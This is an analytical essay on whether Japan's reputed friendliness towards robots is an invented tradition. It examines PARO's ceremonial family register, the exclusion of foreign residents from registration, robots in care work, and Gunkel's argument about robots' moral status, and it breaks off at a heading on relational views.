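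In 2012 Shibata took her to Nanto, the city where he grew up and where workers assemble PARO. He showed her paper and woodcarving workshops, and villages that once made silk and gunpowder. In front of a carved temple gate, he compared people's ability to value such work with their appreciation of the robot. The comparison has some basis, since two workers assemble each seal by hand from more than 200 parts and trim its fur, so that every PARO looks slightly different, which long-term users notice. But companies around the world supply many of the parts, and an automated process makes the microcontrollers. Shibata had also developed the robot in Tsukuba, at MIT and in Zurich, but the story of its origins leaves these places out, and the "birth certificate" that comes with each PARO, in the style of a Japanese family register, gives Nanto as its birthplace.

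HRP-2, a humanoid robot from the same institute, performed the folk dance *Aizu Bandaisan*. The project's stated purpose was to preserve traditional dances in case no human dancers were left to pass them on. The engineers gave Šabanović more practical reasons. They had built the robot in two years, then spent six looking unsuccessfully for a commercial use with industrial partners. They saw dancing as a first step towards harder tasks, and one said that a team that cannot build a robot for entertainment cannot build one for hazardous environments. The dance was itself difficult because its movements were fast enough to damage the robot. A group of country hotels offered to buy HRP-2 as an attraction.

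Culture and engineering limited each other in the design of HRP-2's body. The researchers considered copying Astro Boy but decided against it, mainly because their industrial partner built robots supported by an outer shell, which did not suit his slim, rounded figure. They also worried that people would object to making a little boy work. They eventually hired Yutaka Izubuchi, a designer of the animated series *Patlabor*, in which robots do construction and police work.

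Šabanović's remaining case is *kansei* robotics at Waseda University, where researchers want robots to evaluate the world subjectively. They give their robots what they call a *kokoro* function, after the broad Japanese word for mind. For a robot violinist, they first tried to capture playing "with feeling" by measuring a human player's movements, the score and the sound, but they made progress only after adding listeners' comments on the performance. Šabanović concludes that *kansei* in this case is a relation between what the robot does and how people perceive it, not a characteristic of the robot alone.

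One Waseda professor told Šabanović about presenting this work at a conference on artificial intelligence, where a European in the audience called the approach wrong. The professor attributed the disagreement to culture, saying that Japan has "a strong animism idea" and that people there, as in Korea and China, find it easy to think that there can be mind in stones, trees and artificial things. Šabanović points out that this account ignores American work such as Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet, a robot head that displayed emotions and used emotional drives to govern its behaviour. The European critic may have disagreed with the professor for the same reasons that many American engineers disagreed with Breazeal.

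Only the *kansei* researchers appealed to animism. Shibata appealed to craftsmanship, and HRP-2's builders appealed to folk dance and cartoons. Šabanović's examples are therefore good evidence that roboticists use tradition to win acceptance, but weaker evidence for the narrower claim about animism.

Another Waseda engineer, Atsuo Takanishi, gives a fuller statement of the animist version in *Humanoid Robots, and the Culture and History of the Japanese People* (2011). He attributes Japan's interest in humanoids to its long internal peace under the shoguns, its mechanical dolls, its comics and a Shinto belief in gods "everywhere". He writes that the Japanese see life in a roadside stone, and that this is why they hold memorials for broken needles and hesitate to accept brain death as death. He also mentions that someone, probably a student, had hung a charm from the Munakata shrine on one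 of the laboratory's walking robots.

Some of the history in this article is legend. Takanishi traces a single imperial family back to an emperor who took the throne in 660 BC, citing a chronicle from the eighth century AD. In a 2007 talk he also cited research by Tadanobu Tsunoda, who claimed that Japanese people process the sounds of nature in the left half of the brain and Westerners in the right. Šabanović calls that research controversial. The charm on the robot is better evidence than the chronicle or Tsunoda's research, because someone in a laboratory put it there without a foreign audience in mind.

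### How old the tradition is

Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger introduced the term "invented tradition" for a recent practice or story that people present as ancient to give it authority. Erich Pauer's *Japanische Automaten (karakuri ningyo)* (2010) applies the term to Japan's mechanical dolls. Books on Japanese robots routinely begin with one of these dolls, a boy who rolls forward with a cup of tea, stops when the guest takes it and returns when the guest puts the cup back. The nippon.com article *The Dolls that Sparked Japan's Love of Robots* calls such dolls "the starting point of Japan's love affair with robots".

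Pauer could find no direct connection between karakuri dolls and robots. The craft of making the dolls peaked in the mid-nineteenth century, and people then largely forgot its details. When news of the first American robots reached Japan in the 1920s, nobody thought of the dolls. The word *karakuri* does not appear in the first Japanese history of technology, written by Hiroto Saigusa in 1940, in a history of more than 900 pages from 1962, or in a 25-volume series completed in 1966. Saigusa knew about the dolls and planned to reprint a 1796 manual on building them. He admired their precision but noted that nobody had managed to develop them into industrial machines.

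Pauer argues that these historians could have connected the dolls with robots even without modern robots for comparison, because the "artificial human" who serves people in daily life had been a familiar idea in Japan since the 1920s. He dates the recent enthusiasm to a publicly funded research programme on *monozukuri* that began in 1990, when Japan already had a large robot industry. In his view, the programme's supporters wanted to refute the common Western opinion that Japan had industrialised only with Western knowledge and help. He calls the result "History Marketing" and adds that Western industrial countries do it too.

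The dolls could still have inspired engineers without passing on any technology. Takanishi argues that they differ from European automata because they respond to people, as the tea-server does when someone lifts the cup. Japanese designers who grew up with pictures of it may well have wanted to build something similar. But most of them could have grown up with such pictures only after the dolls became popular again. Šabanović, relying on Kenji Ito, places this revival in the 1960s, when people cited the dolls as evidence against the view that Japanese technology depended on foreign inventions. Pauer dates their rediscovery by historians to the 1940s and the wider enthusiasm to after 1990. Neither account would make the dolls a continuous influence from the Edo period.

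Robots in Japanese fiction have not always been friendly. Ito's *Vor Astro Boy* (2010) compares the hero that Tezuka introduced in 1951 with robots in earlier fiction. The most menacing is Mister F., from a 1939 novel by Jūza Unno. A Russian scientist builds this robot as the double of a Japanese boy and brings it to Japan to take the boy's place and carry out secret operations. It has no personality and runs amok when it breaks down. Ito reads it as a symbol of Japan's fear of being scientifically inferior.

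Šabanović summarises the popular images of the 1930s as showing threatening machines arriving from abroad, but Ito's own examples are more varied. Unno also wrote about Annette, a passive artificial girl made of synthetic tissue, and Princess Olga, who has an electric brain and is a very capable assistant to a Japanese scientist but cannot make friends. The hero of Gajō Sakamoto's comic *Tank Tankurō* is a clumsy iron ball with a topknot who pulls swords and cannons out of holes in his body. Outside fiction, the journalist Makoto Nishimura built Gakutensoku, a robot that had fluid facial expressions and wrote messages with a mechanical pen. According to nippon.com's *Japan’s First Robot*, he presented it in 1928 at a Kyoto exposition celebrating the emperor's coronation.

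Jennifer Robertson (2020) even remarks in passing, in *No Place for Robots*, that people in Japan have seen robots very positively since the 1920s, when the Czech play that gave robots their name reached Tokyo. This is hard to reconcile with Mister F. But even a mixed record weakens the claim that the Japanese have always seen robots as friends. Ito finds that Japanese robots before the war did not differ much from European ones, such as those in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. A machine that was intelligent, independent, kind and able to make its own moral judgments was almost unknown.

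Ito attributes the change to an enthusiasm for science that spread through occupied Japan after 1945. Its symbol was atomic energy, which seemed to make anything possible, and Ito finds it ironic that the enthusiasm grew out of defeat and the atomic bombs. Astro Boy's Japanese name includes the word "Atom", and he is powered by a nuclear engine. This explanation is a serious rival to the religious one because it accounts for the timing. Shinto was at least as prominent in 1939 as in 1951, so Shinto alone cannot explain why the friendly thinking robot appeared when it did. American children also accepted helpful cartoon robots, which weakens the possible reply that religion made readers receptive to Astro Boy once Tezuka had drawn him.

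### The Inobe family

In 2007 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government presented Innovation 25, a plan for Japanese society in 2025. Robertson reported in The American Interest that the plan promoted a "robotic lifestyle" and set aside $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. It included an illustrated story about an imaginary family of the future, the Inobes, whose name is short for *inobēshon*, "innovation". The government also published the story as a graphic book.

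Robertson analyses this family in *Looking Ahead by Going Back* (2018). A married couple lives with their children and the husband's or wife's parents in an *ie*, the traditional household headed by a man. Robots, including a humanoid housekeeper, take over the housework and much of the care of children and grandparents. The wife can keep her career by working from home. Robertson thinks the plan rests on the assumption that women will be more willing to marry, have more children and live with their in-laws if they have robot maids and nannies. She therefore suggests calling it "renovation" rather than innovation, and she calls the use of new machines to restore an old social order "retro-tech".

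On this reading, the plan leaves out other options open to a government worried about low birth rates. Shibe and Tebble write in their review of Robertson's book for the Japan Society that Abe's administration supported humanoid robots while neglecting day-care centres, which would have allowed mothers to work outside the home. The story also gave readers no prompt to ask why the family's men do not do more of the housework. Immigration was another alternative, and one researcher who had helped write a ministry plan told Šabanović that robots succeed in Japan partly because foreign workers make people nervous.

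Robertson's evidence shows what kind of household the planners chose to depict, but is less conclusive about why. They may have wanted to restore the patriarchal family, or they may have placed unfamiliar machines in a familiar home because that is how advertisers usually introduce new products. Robertson herself gives an American parallel. Advertisements for Jibo, which its American makers launched in 2014 as "the first family robot", and for a device called Mother showed both products in the homes of prosperous white nuclear families. If companies in both countries use this conservative image of the family, it does not depend on anything peculiar to Japanese culture. Shibe and Tebble also regret that Robertson concentrates on the government and says little about others who repeated or opposed its vision.

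Innovation 25 relies mainly on the tradition of the family, and its case didn't depend on the public having heard of kami. Takanishi's account of a 2004 symposium on robot ethics in Sanremo is a better example of animism obscuring a choice. European speakers feared that domestic robots would widen the gap between rich and poor, and they opposed military uses. The Americans defended military robots. The Japanese participants thought it was too early to discuss ethical problems and wanted to find useful applications first, since otherwise there would never be a market. These were policy positions that anyone in any country could hold, but Takanishi explains the Japanese one by the nation's history and its view that there is life in all things. A reader who accepts this explanation has no reason to ask whether the Japanese researchers were right to postpone the discussion, or whether other people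 in Japan agreed with them.

### Robots in use

Robertson writes that most robots in Japan are still prototypes, which people meet under close supervision in showrooms, department stores, science museums and a few hospitals and schools. Foreign visitors who expect humanoids on the streets of Tokyo will not find them. Companies often speed up their publicity films ten to thirty times and edit them so that the robots seem to move smoothly. Robertson was describing the late 2010s, and robots have improved since, but the belief that the Japanese live among robots was already common then.

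In Prochaska-Meyer and Wagner's interview *Japan auf dem Weg zu einer Roboter-Gesellschaft?* (2022), Wagner looked back on two decades of forecasts. Planners had predicted a large market for care robots by 2010, but it did not appear. They had imagined a two-legged robot nurse, which turned out to be too expensive, too big for Japanese flats and dangerous if it fell over. Ministries then moved their support to simpler aids, such as walking frames with satellite navigation and beds that turn into wheelchairs. Officials still call these products robots, and Wagner suspects they do so because the word sounds modern.

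The Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 further weakened this optimism. Japan had no robots that could work reliably in the damaged reactors, so the operators had to use American ones. Engineers had earlier built prototypes for such emergencies, but nobody developed them further. According to Wagner, investing in them would have implied that nuclear power was not safe.

In early 2020 Wagner and colleagues interviewed staff at a hospital, a nursing home, a kindergarten, a home for disabled people and a centre for care equipment in Kanazawa. They asked about the working day rather than about care robots, because asking what people thought of care robots would imply that such robots exist and work. Staff at the nursing home and the equipment centre said that developers were missing what care workers needed. The head of the nursing home said that engineers should volunteer there for a month. Some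 staff could imagine benefits, such as a robot with endless patience for conversation, but they worried about cost and about who would store the data from all the sensors.

City officials had recommended the kindergarten as especially advanced in its use of technology. The head had introduced computers in the office, which saved teachers from typing up reports, but the teachers had never heard of the robots that companies were developing for kindergartens. When the researchers showed them pictures of the robots, the teachers were very critical and said that small children need warmth and contact with people and nature.

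The study covered a few workplaces in one city, and the team could not interview the patients and residents. But the anthropologist James Wright came to a similar conclusion after fieldwork in a Japanese nursing home that was testing three robots. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he describes how staff had to move, set up and supervise the machines, which added to their work.

Low use does not show that people dislike robots, since a nurse may be fond of PARO and still have no time to fetch it. It matters more for interpreting the surveys, because if few respondents have ever lived or worked with a social robot, their answers are about robots they know from comics, advertisements and exhibitions, many of which companies and ministries produced to make robots attractive.

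This image of Japan also affects policy abroad. Wagner reports that some German public funding programmes have described robots as already well established in Japanese care and concluded that Germany must catch up. She calls the image techno-orientalist and has made correcting it something of a mission.

Recent promotion of robots does not always rely on tradition. *Staging the Robot*, a study based on fourteen months in robotics laboratories in Japan and Britain in 2022 and 2023, opens with a prominent Japanese roboticist addressing a conference of more than 3,000 people. He quoted John F. Kennedy's "We choose to go to the Moon" and promised that robots with artificial intelligence would "completely transform society". Like Wagner, the study criticises researchers, officials and the media for presenting care robots as already safe and efficient. This speaker, however, drew on an American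 story about the future rather than on Japanese tradition. One speech cannot establish a trend, but it suggests that promoters treat tradition as one of several means of persuasion.

### Invented and sincere

Many of the roboticists are probably sincere, although talk of instruments and marketing can make them sound cynical. The Waseda professor defended his animist account of mind before a sceptical foreign audience, where it did him no good. Shibata has spent decades perfecting PARO and seems proud of his city. Engineers grew up with Astro Boy and the same popular books on Shinto as everyone else. They also do not all agree, as they probably would if they were merely following a national marketing plan. In interviews in 2017, Masahiro Mori, who had argued that robots have buddha-nature, and the android builder Hiroshi Ishiguro both dismissed the supposed link with Shinto as populist nonsense.

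The story can serve a purpose even if the people telling it believe it, and their belief can make them more persuasive. Officials and companies could pick out engineers who believed the story and give them an audience, without anyone having to lie. But it would be wrong to claim that a ministry invented techno-animism. Umesao, an anthropologist describing New Year customs, gave his lecture on the gods in machines in 1973, long before "partner robots".

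Šabanović avoids the choice between belief and manipulation with her idea of "repeated assembly". Each generation puts its culture together again from existing practices, objects and ideas, and changes it a little each time. When Shibata compares PARO with woodcarving, he uses people's respect for the carvers to gain respect for the robot, but he also extends the meaning of craft to include a designer who coordinates suppliers on several continents. Nanto's silk museum now displays PARO on locally woven cloth, and if the robot is still there in a hundred years, residents will be right to call it part of their heritage. On this view, technology and culture shape each other, and an invented tradition can still be genuine.

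She does not excuse the roboticists, however. She thinks they rely on "untested and unquestioned cultural assumptions", above all that Japanese culture is uniform, and rarely consider whether other people want the future they are designing. The engineers who used HRP-2 to preserve a traditional dance treated the dance as finished. The robot repeats the recorded steps exactly, whereas human dancers adapt a dance to their audience and to the times, which helps keep it alive.

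Her account is persuasive about the present, but it does little to support explanations of Japanese attitudes based on ancient religion. If engineers, officials and users have been reassembling the culture since the war, some of the attitudes surveys now measure may result from the promotion of robots. A woman in Nagoya who says that a robot could have a soul may have got the idea from her grandmother, who took worn-out needles to a temple, or from a day at the 2005 Expo, and her survey answer would be the same either way.

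## A family register for a robot seal and the rights of foreign residents

Writers who argue that Japan already treats robots as more than equipment often cite the family register that Nanto City gave to PARO, a seal-shaped therapy robot. PARO's designer presents it as a product of local craftsmanship. The philosopher David Gunkel uses the case to challenge the view that robots are merely tools. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson draws a more pessimistic conclusion, because foreigners who have spent their whole lives in Japan cannot have such a register. Both arguments depend on what the city actually issued.

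### What a family register does

Japan records its nationals in family registers, or *koseki*, which city halls keep under the supervision of the Ministry of Justice. *The Robot Koseki* (Jones, 2018) explains the system to foreign lawyers. A register usually covers a married couple and the children who share their surname. Officials enter births, adoptions, marriages, divorces and deaths, and an extract proves who someone's relatives are. The registered address doesn't have to be anyone's home, and hundreds of people have reportedly chosen Tokyo Disneyland.

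Registration also creates some family ties. A couple who hold a wedding are not legally married until they register the marriage. When an airliner crashed on its way from Osaka to Matsuyama in 1966, twelve newlywed couples died, none of whom had registered. The spouses were therefore not legally related, which reportedly complicated the negotiations over compensation.

Only Japanese nationals have a family register. A foreigner who marries a Japanese citizen appears in the spouse's register as a note in the margin. Foreigners can get their own register by naturalising, but they must give up any other nationality. Some people born in Japan to Japanese parents also lack a register. Jones cites an estimate that about 3,000 births a year go unregistered, and some of these children reach adulthood "legally invisible".

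The exclusion of foreigners has a colonial history. Japan kept separate registers for its subjects in Korea and Taiwan. They had fewer political rights than people on Japanese registers and less freedom to move to the Japanese islands. When the peace treaty took effect in 1952, the Ministry of Justice declared that everyone on a Korean or Taiwanese register had lost Japanese nationality. This included ethnic Japanese who had married into Korean families, while Koreans who had married into Japanese families kept their nationality. In 2014 Robertson put the Korean minority at about 900,000 people, of whom a third had naturalised. The rest had no Japanese register, although many of their families had lived in Japan for generations.

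### What PARO received

McCoy (2016), in *Research*, reports a talk in Alaska in which Robertson said that the government had granted PARO a koseki, or family register, in 2010. The register named PARO's designer, Takanori Shibata, as the legal father and gave 7 November 2010 as the date of birth. Robertson reasoned that having a Japanese father entitled PARO to a register, "confirming that robots have an avenue to citizenship". Kureha, citing Robertson's 2017 book, names Nanto City as the issuer and gives the year as 2011. Šabanović, who toured Nanto with Shibata in June 2012, instead describes a birth certificate in the style of a family register that comes with every PARO.

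Two of these three accounts go back to Robertson, so they do not confirm each other. The date of birth is also puzzling, because PARO had been on sale in Japan since 2005. Perhaps 7 November 2010 was the day the city presented the document, in which case 2010 is the right year, or perhaps it was the day workers finished one particular robot. People could have mistaken an honorary document for a legal one because city halls also keep the real registers.

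The accounts are consistent if Nanto granted PARO a ceremonial register around the end of 2010 and the manufacturer supplies a certificate of similar design with each robot. Alternatively, the certificate may be the only document, and the story of a grant may have come from it.

The document could not have made PARO a Japanese citizen in either case. According to Jones, officials can enter only family relationships that the Civil Code recognises, and they reject other filings. The code has no procedure for making an engineer the father of a machine. A valid entry would also have had absurd consequences. Under Japanese law, Shibata and PARO would have had to support each other, and PARO would have become one of his heirs. Someone would then have had to decide which of several thousand PAROs was the heir.

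Other official decisions treat PARO as equipment. Shibata reports in *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot* that there are 4,000 units in more than thirty countries, that PARO is approved as a medical device in the United States, and that the city of Okayama lets people use long-term care insurance to pay for it. In a 2025 presentation, Nanto City lists robot production among its industries and gives its population as 45,669, including 1,074 foreigners.

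### Residence cards for a seal and a cartoon robot

Japanese local governments had been giving honorary papers to animals and fictional characters for years. These were usually certificates of residence, which show where a person lives and are separate from the family register. One well-documented case is Tama-chan, a live seal that appeared in rivers around Tokyo and Yokohama in 2002. According to The Japan Times' *Ward registers wayward seal as resident* (2003), Yokohama's Nishi Ward registered him in February 2003 as Tamao Nishi, a male living on the bank of the Katabira River, with his family register in the Bering Sea. Kindergarten children applied on his behalf. Ward officials said that the card and application form differed from real ones and that they did not count the seal in the population.

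Readers abroad got a different impression. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Tama-chan' gets seal of approval from a charmed Japan* reported that Yokohama had "legally registered the mammal". The story of PARO's family register may have changed as people retold it, in the same way.

Niiza made Astro Boy an honorary resident in 2003. Kasukabe did the same for the cartoon boy Crayon Shin-chan in 2004, as did Kushiro for a sea otter in 2009. In 2010 Tokyo's Itabashi Ward was issuing certificates to dogs. These cases make it harder to read PARO's register as a judgement about what robots are, since nobody thinks Kasukabe was recognising a cartoon character as a person. Such gestures are not unique to Japan, and Shinto cannot explain why Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a humanoid robot, Sophia, a citizen.

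Tama-chan's card angered some foreign residents. The activist Debito Arudou explained in The Japan Times' *Sealing the deal on public meetings* (2003) that foreigners paid residents' tax, but only citizens could register as residents. Ten days after the ward registered the seal, about twenty people demonstrated there in seal costumes or with whiskers painted on their faces. The Japan Times' *Foreigners seek same rights as seal* (2003) reports that they demanded the same registration for long-term foreign residents, which would help them apply for driving licences and housing loans. Foreigners entered the ordinary residence registry in 2012, but the family register is still closed to them.

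### Robertson's argument

Robertson combined these grievances with an account of robot policy in a 2014 article, "Human rights vs. robot rights". The argument has three premises:

- Nationwide surveys suggest that Japanese people are more comfortable living and working with robots than with foreign carers and migrant workers.
- The country is counting on robots to revive the economy and make up for a shrinking, ageing population, and so to preserve its supposed ethnic homogeneity.
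- Some roboticists and politicians want to give robots citizenship, although the state has a poor record on the rights of ethnic minorities and of foreigners whose families have lived in Japan for generations.

Robertson concludes that robots could gain civil status before some humans do, and that this raises serious questions about what citizenship and human rights are.

In the 2017 book, as Kureha summarises it, Robertson adds that Japan gives members of the Japanese people, whether human or robot, the special position that Western countries give to humans. On Robertson's reading, PARO qualified for a family register because its father was Japanese. This interpretation undermines the use of PARO as evidence for animism, because if all things have spirits, a robot seal from Boston has as strong a claim to a register as one from Nanto.

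The 1952 decision complicates the claim about ethnicity, since it deprived some ethnic Japanese of their nationality because of the families they had married into. But it supports the broader point that the register has served to separate insiders from outsiders, and that the state has sometimes done so without regard to where people had spent their lives.

### Comfort with robots and with foreigners

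Surveys on this subject can easily confuse a preference for machines over people with a preference for Japanese people over foreigners. A woman who needs help in the bath may prefer a robot to a foreign carer because she would be embarrassed in front of any stranger. Ema (2018) gives an example from the hotel industry in *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots*. The manager of a Japanese hotel with robot receptionists and porters told Ema he thought the hotel would suit guests who especially wanted privacy.

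A survey would also have to offer a Japanese carer to separate the two preferences. Ranking the Japanese carer first, the robot second and the foreign carer last would best support Robertson. If respondents put the robot ahead of both humans, they may only be shy about being cared for by a person. The survey should also specify the task, because someone may want a robot to lift them out of bed but a person to talk to over breakfast.

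Even the ranking that favours Robertson would need careful interpretation. Respondents may worry that they and a foreign carer will not understand each other, which training in Japanese could resolve. They may also be comparing an ideal machine from an advertisement with a person whose possible faults they can easily imagine. Some may also be prejudiced, as a respondent would be who rejected an experienced carer with fluent Japanese because she is Indonesian, but a general question about comfort cannot distinguish these respondents from the others.

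### Robots as a substitute for immigration

Robertson's premise about immigration has two parts, which need different evidence. One concerns what officials wanted, and the other concerns what happened in workplaces.

The evidence about motives is fairly good for the years when Robertson was writing. In 2010 The American Interest reported the economy ministry's forecast that the robot industry and its spin-offs would dominate the global market in the twenty-first century, as Japanese cars had earlier. In 2009 Shin Nakayama published the bestseller *Robots Will Rescue Japan!* Meanwhile the government admitted nurses and care workers from the Philippines and Indonesia but made them take a Japanese-language examination that Robertson judged so difficult that well-trained applicants had almost no chance of passing.

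Later writers have repeated the point. *Haptic Creatures*, a study of emotionally appealing robots, says the government prefers technology to issuing more visas for care workers, and cites a 2007 article by Robertson. An article on the website of the Society for East Asian Anthropology mentions ethnographers who worry that official support for care robots gives the machines more rights than potential carers from Southeast Asia. The word "rights" is misleading here, because a subsidy for a robot benefits its manufacturer and perhaps its user but gives the robot no claim against anyone.

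The premise that Japan has a policy of using robots to keep foreigners out has become hard to reconcile with what has happened in care work. Japan opened new visa routes for care workers in 2017 and 2019. In October 2024 the labour ministry counted about 116,000 foreign employees in medicine and welfare, 28 per cent more than a year earlier, though that figure includes hospital staff as well as carers.

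PARO has had a much smaller part in Japanese care. Okayama began lending PARO to residents in February 2014. By March 2024, 144 people had used the scheme, only 28 of them for more than a year, according to figures compiled for Okayama City. In the final year it had between seven and twelve continuing users a month. PARO cannot wash, lift or feed anyone, so it could not have replaced many carers. The robots that James Wright watched in a nursing home made extra work for the staff.

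Robots have replaced workers elsewhere. The hotel that Ema studied cut its staff by a third, though its managers had intended to replace more of them. Robots could clean the corridors, but people still had to clean the rooms because guests complained about a single hair or a little dust.

A defender of Robertson could reply that Japan would have admitted more care workers, and sooner, if politicians had not expected robots to solve the problem. This is plausible, and the number of robots in use does not refute it, because politicians can delay a decision while waiting for robots that never arrive. Showing that this happened would require evidence from the visa debates, such as ministers citing care robots as a reason to reject a proposal.

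Kureha similarly but more cautiously suggests that praise for a specially Japanese friendliness towards robots might make people more willing to accept the machines but less willing to accept immigrant workers, leaving Japan with fewer ways to deal with its labour shortage. People can also use talk of national difference to cut a discussion short. Kureha repeats Robertson's report that Japanese roboticists often interrupted questions about women's work by calling them a Western way of thinking. A roboticist could dismiss a question about immigration in the same way.

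### Whether machines gain at people's expense

The premise about civil status is partly right. Nanto and Nishi Ward did give symbolic membership to a robot and a seal while the law excluded long-settled people from legal membership. In 2014, the year of Robertson's article, the Supreme Court ruled that foreign residents had no legal right to welfare benefits. But the robot and the seal received no rights, and foreign residents can become citizens, though the process is demanding, while PARO cannot. Robots would gain a higher civil status than foreign residents only if politicians gave symbolic membership legal force, and PARO's register did not make that more likely.

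Kindness to machines does not normally reduce kindness to people, either. In the survey by Ikari and colleagues, the respondents with the most empathic concern for other people also objected most to the mistreatment of robots, in both Japan and the United States. Public money is different, because a ministry that spends a billion yen developing a care robot cannot spend that money on language classes for foreign carers. Voters can object to that choice whatever they think about the moral status of robots.

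Officials in Yokohama had told foreigners for years that they could not register as residents, then made up a card for a seal within months of its arrival because people liked it. This gave the protesters a better complaint than any claim that the seal had taken something from them. The card had no legal force, but it showed that the ward's officials knew how to make someone feel welcome. Such a gesture can insult the people it excludes even when it takes nothing from them. It can also help them get attention, since a man in a seal costume will get into the newspapers more easily than a petition about the residence law.

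### A register of who is responsible

Jones proposes a family register (koseki) for robots to help establish who is liable when one injures someone, not to recognize robots' spirits or protect their welfare. The victim may not know whether to sue the manufacturer, the programmer, the owner or the user. Family law already deals with children, who also move about unpredictably and cannot answer for what they do, and a koseki shows who has authority over each child. Jones would therefore treat robots as "perpetual children" and record the people in the role of parents.

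An entry would name a robot's maker, its owner, whoever controls its software and possibly its user. Owners would remain liable until they registered a sale, which would give them a reason to keep the record up to date. To qualify, a robot might need a remote emergency switch, a recorder for investigating accidents and perhaps proof of insurance. The law could then favour registered robots, for instance by requiring victims to prove negligence only if the robot that hurt them was registered. Industry could set up the register without waiting for a government.

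Car registration already does some of this, but Jones replies that a car's registered owner is unlikely to be responsible for an accident when someone else is driving, and that a car does not make its own decisions. The analogy with children is also limited, because parents must look after their children as well as pay for the windows they break, whereas the duties in Jones's scheme are mainly towards other people. He regards robot personhood as largely speculative, and allows only in a footnote that registration might be a first step towards a robot's "adulthood".

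Jones repeats that he does not mean to praise the koseki as a way of regulating human families. He wants a robot register to have the same features that make the koseki harmful to people. A sharp division between insiders and outsiders is discriminatory when applied to people, but it could keep unsafe robots off the streets. His proposal shows that a robot could have a real register, with legal consequences for its owner and makers, and still have no moral status.

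### "Quasi-members" of society

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published ethical guidelines in 2017 that come closer to describing AI as a member of society. The organization had set up an ethics committee after critics accused it of sexism for a journal cover that depicted a vacuum cleaner as a girl cleaning a room. Most of the guidelines concern researchers' conduct, but Article 9 requires AI to follow the same rules as the organization's members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society".

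Ema attributes the clause to researchers' desire to create a human-like AI, and calls for closer thought about what quasi-membership would mean. Article 9 sets a condition for AI to meet but does not say what AI would receive in return, so reading robot rights into it goes beyond the text. A company is a quasi-member in this sense, since it must obey the law and pay its debts even though it has no feelings.

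Ema also reminded the audience that many people do not have enough rights. This remark suggests asking whom the researchers meant by "society". Foreigners in Yokohama in 2003 paid the same tax as their neighbours but could not register as residents, and "quasi-member" would have described them well. The remark does not imply that concern for machines must wait until all people are treated justly, a rule that would also postpone concern for animals indefinitely.

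## From a culture's attitude to a machine's moral status

Suppose that people in Japan do see soul in robots and treat them kindly (P1), and that they do so because of an old religious view of nature (P2). This would not settle whether other societies should adopt the attitude (P3), or whether it shows that people who deny robots moral status are prejudiced (P4). P1 and P2 are claims about people, so inferring P4 from them requires a further premise that connects them to the moral status of machines.

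### Gunkel's argument from ethnocentrism

David Gunkel makes the best-known academic case for P4 in *Robot Rights* (2018). He is responding to principles that a group of academics, lawyers and people from industry and the arts drafted in 2010 at a meeting of two British research councils. Their paper, *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017), calls robots "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools", and adds that humans must always be responsible for how robots behave. As Kureha summarises Gunkel's objection, this seems right from the standpoint of Western culture but not from that of some other cultures, and treating the Western standpoint as universal is ethnocentric. Gunkel's example of another culture is Japan, and his evidence is the family register that Nanto City gave to PARO.

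The argument has three steps:

- The drafters present "robots are tools" as true for everyone.
- People in Japan treat robots as more than tools.
- Therefore "robots are tools" is a Western view that its supporters have mistaken for a universal one.

The conclusion follows from the second step if "a Western view" means one that many people elsewhere do not share, but not if it means one supported only by Western custom. People can disagree about something that one side has good reasons to believe. Acceptance of evolution, for example, varies widely between countries, but this does not show whether evolution happened. The second reading also undermines the Japanese attitude, because growing up in Osaka would make someone's opinion of robots a mere prejudice just as growing up in Birmingham would.

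Gunkel probably intends the weaker reading. The reviewer in Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights* suspects him of using robots as a "backdoor" to a discussion of how people have granted and withheld rights in the past. In slides for a talk, Gunkel (2019) separates whether robots can have rights from whether they should, and sets out the four possible combinations of answers. He takes this separation from David Hume, who argued that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. By the same standard, nothing follows from the statement "people in Japan treat robots as more than tools" about how anyone ought to treat a robot.

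Japan may not be a counterexample to the drafters' main point. They called robots tools to say who is responsible for the damage when a robot breaks the law or hurts someone. Responsibility is different from moral status, as Gunkel himself explains. Nobody holds a dog responsible for barking at the postman, but the postman would wrong the dog by kicking it. A family that held a funeral for their robot dog would be treating it as more than a tool, but they could still agree with the British principles about responsibility and expect the manufacturer to pay if the robot's battery had burned down the kitchen.

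But the drafters went further in places. They wrote that "robots are simply not people" and that human safety will always matter more than the safety of machines. They also knew that people from other cultures would see their work with different "assumptions, myths and narratives". They raised this as a problem of communication and did not consider that one of those people might be right, so Gunkel's complaint is fair on this point.

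Kureha checks Gunkel's claim about Japan against the evidence. He concludes that the evidence partly supports the idea that Japanese people see soul in artefacts, but does not support a special friendliness towards robots or a religious explanation for it. This is a good reply to anyone who offers Japan as a real counterexample, but it does not settle what would follow if some society did have the attitude Gunkel describes, which depends on where moral status comes from.

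### If moral status depends on properties

In *Social Robots and Society*, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) distinguish two approaches to whether robots deserve moral consideration, one based on the robot's properties and the other on how people relate to it. For most philosophers, the relevant property is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. Jeremy Bentham made this the test for animals when he asked whether they can suffer.

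On the property view, a people's attitude cannot give a robot moral status, any more than a nation's affection for its flag can make the flag feel pain. It could still be evidence that robots are sentient. But an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if true ÷ probability if false)

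Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that people in Japan would see soul in robots if robots were sentient, and the same chance if they were not. The ratio of the two chances is then one, so learning that people in Japan see soul in robots doesn't change the odds that robots are sentient. The two chances are probably close, since people in Japan have held memorial services for sewing needles and dolls, which feel nothing.

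P2 makes this worse for the defender. If the attitude has an ancient origin, it took shape long before there were any robots, for reasons unconnected with how robots work, so people would have it whatever robots turned out to be like. Someone who holds the property view should therefore give the Japanese attitude less weight as evidence if P2 is true than if people had formed it by living with robots and watching them closely.

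Even the attitude of people who live with robots would be evidence of the robots' moral status only because of what those people had noticed, which others can check for themselves. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded from his conversations with the language model LaMDA that it was sentient. His nationality has little bearing on that claim, which can be assessed by examining the conversations and the model.

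A tradition can also contribute arguments about which property matters for moral status. A Buddhist philosopher might argue, for example, that sentience is the wrong test. The argument would have to persuade people on its merits, and the number of Japanese people who share its conclusion would add little to it.

### If moral status depends on relations

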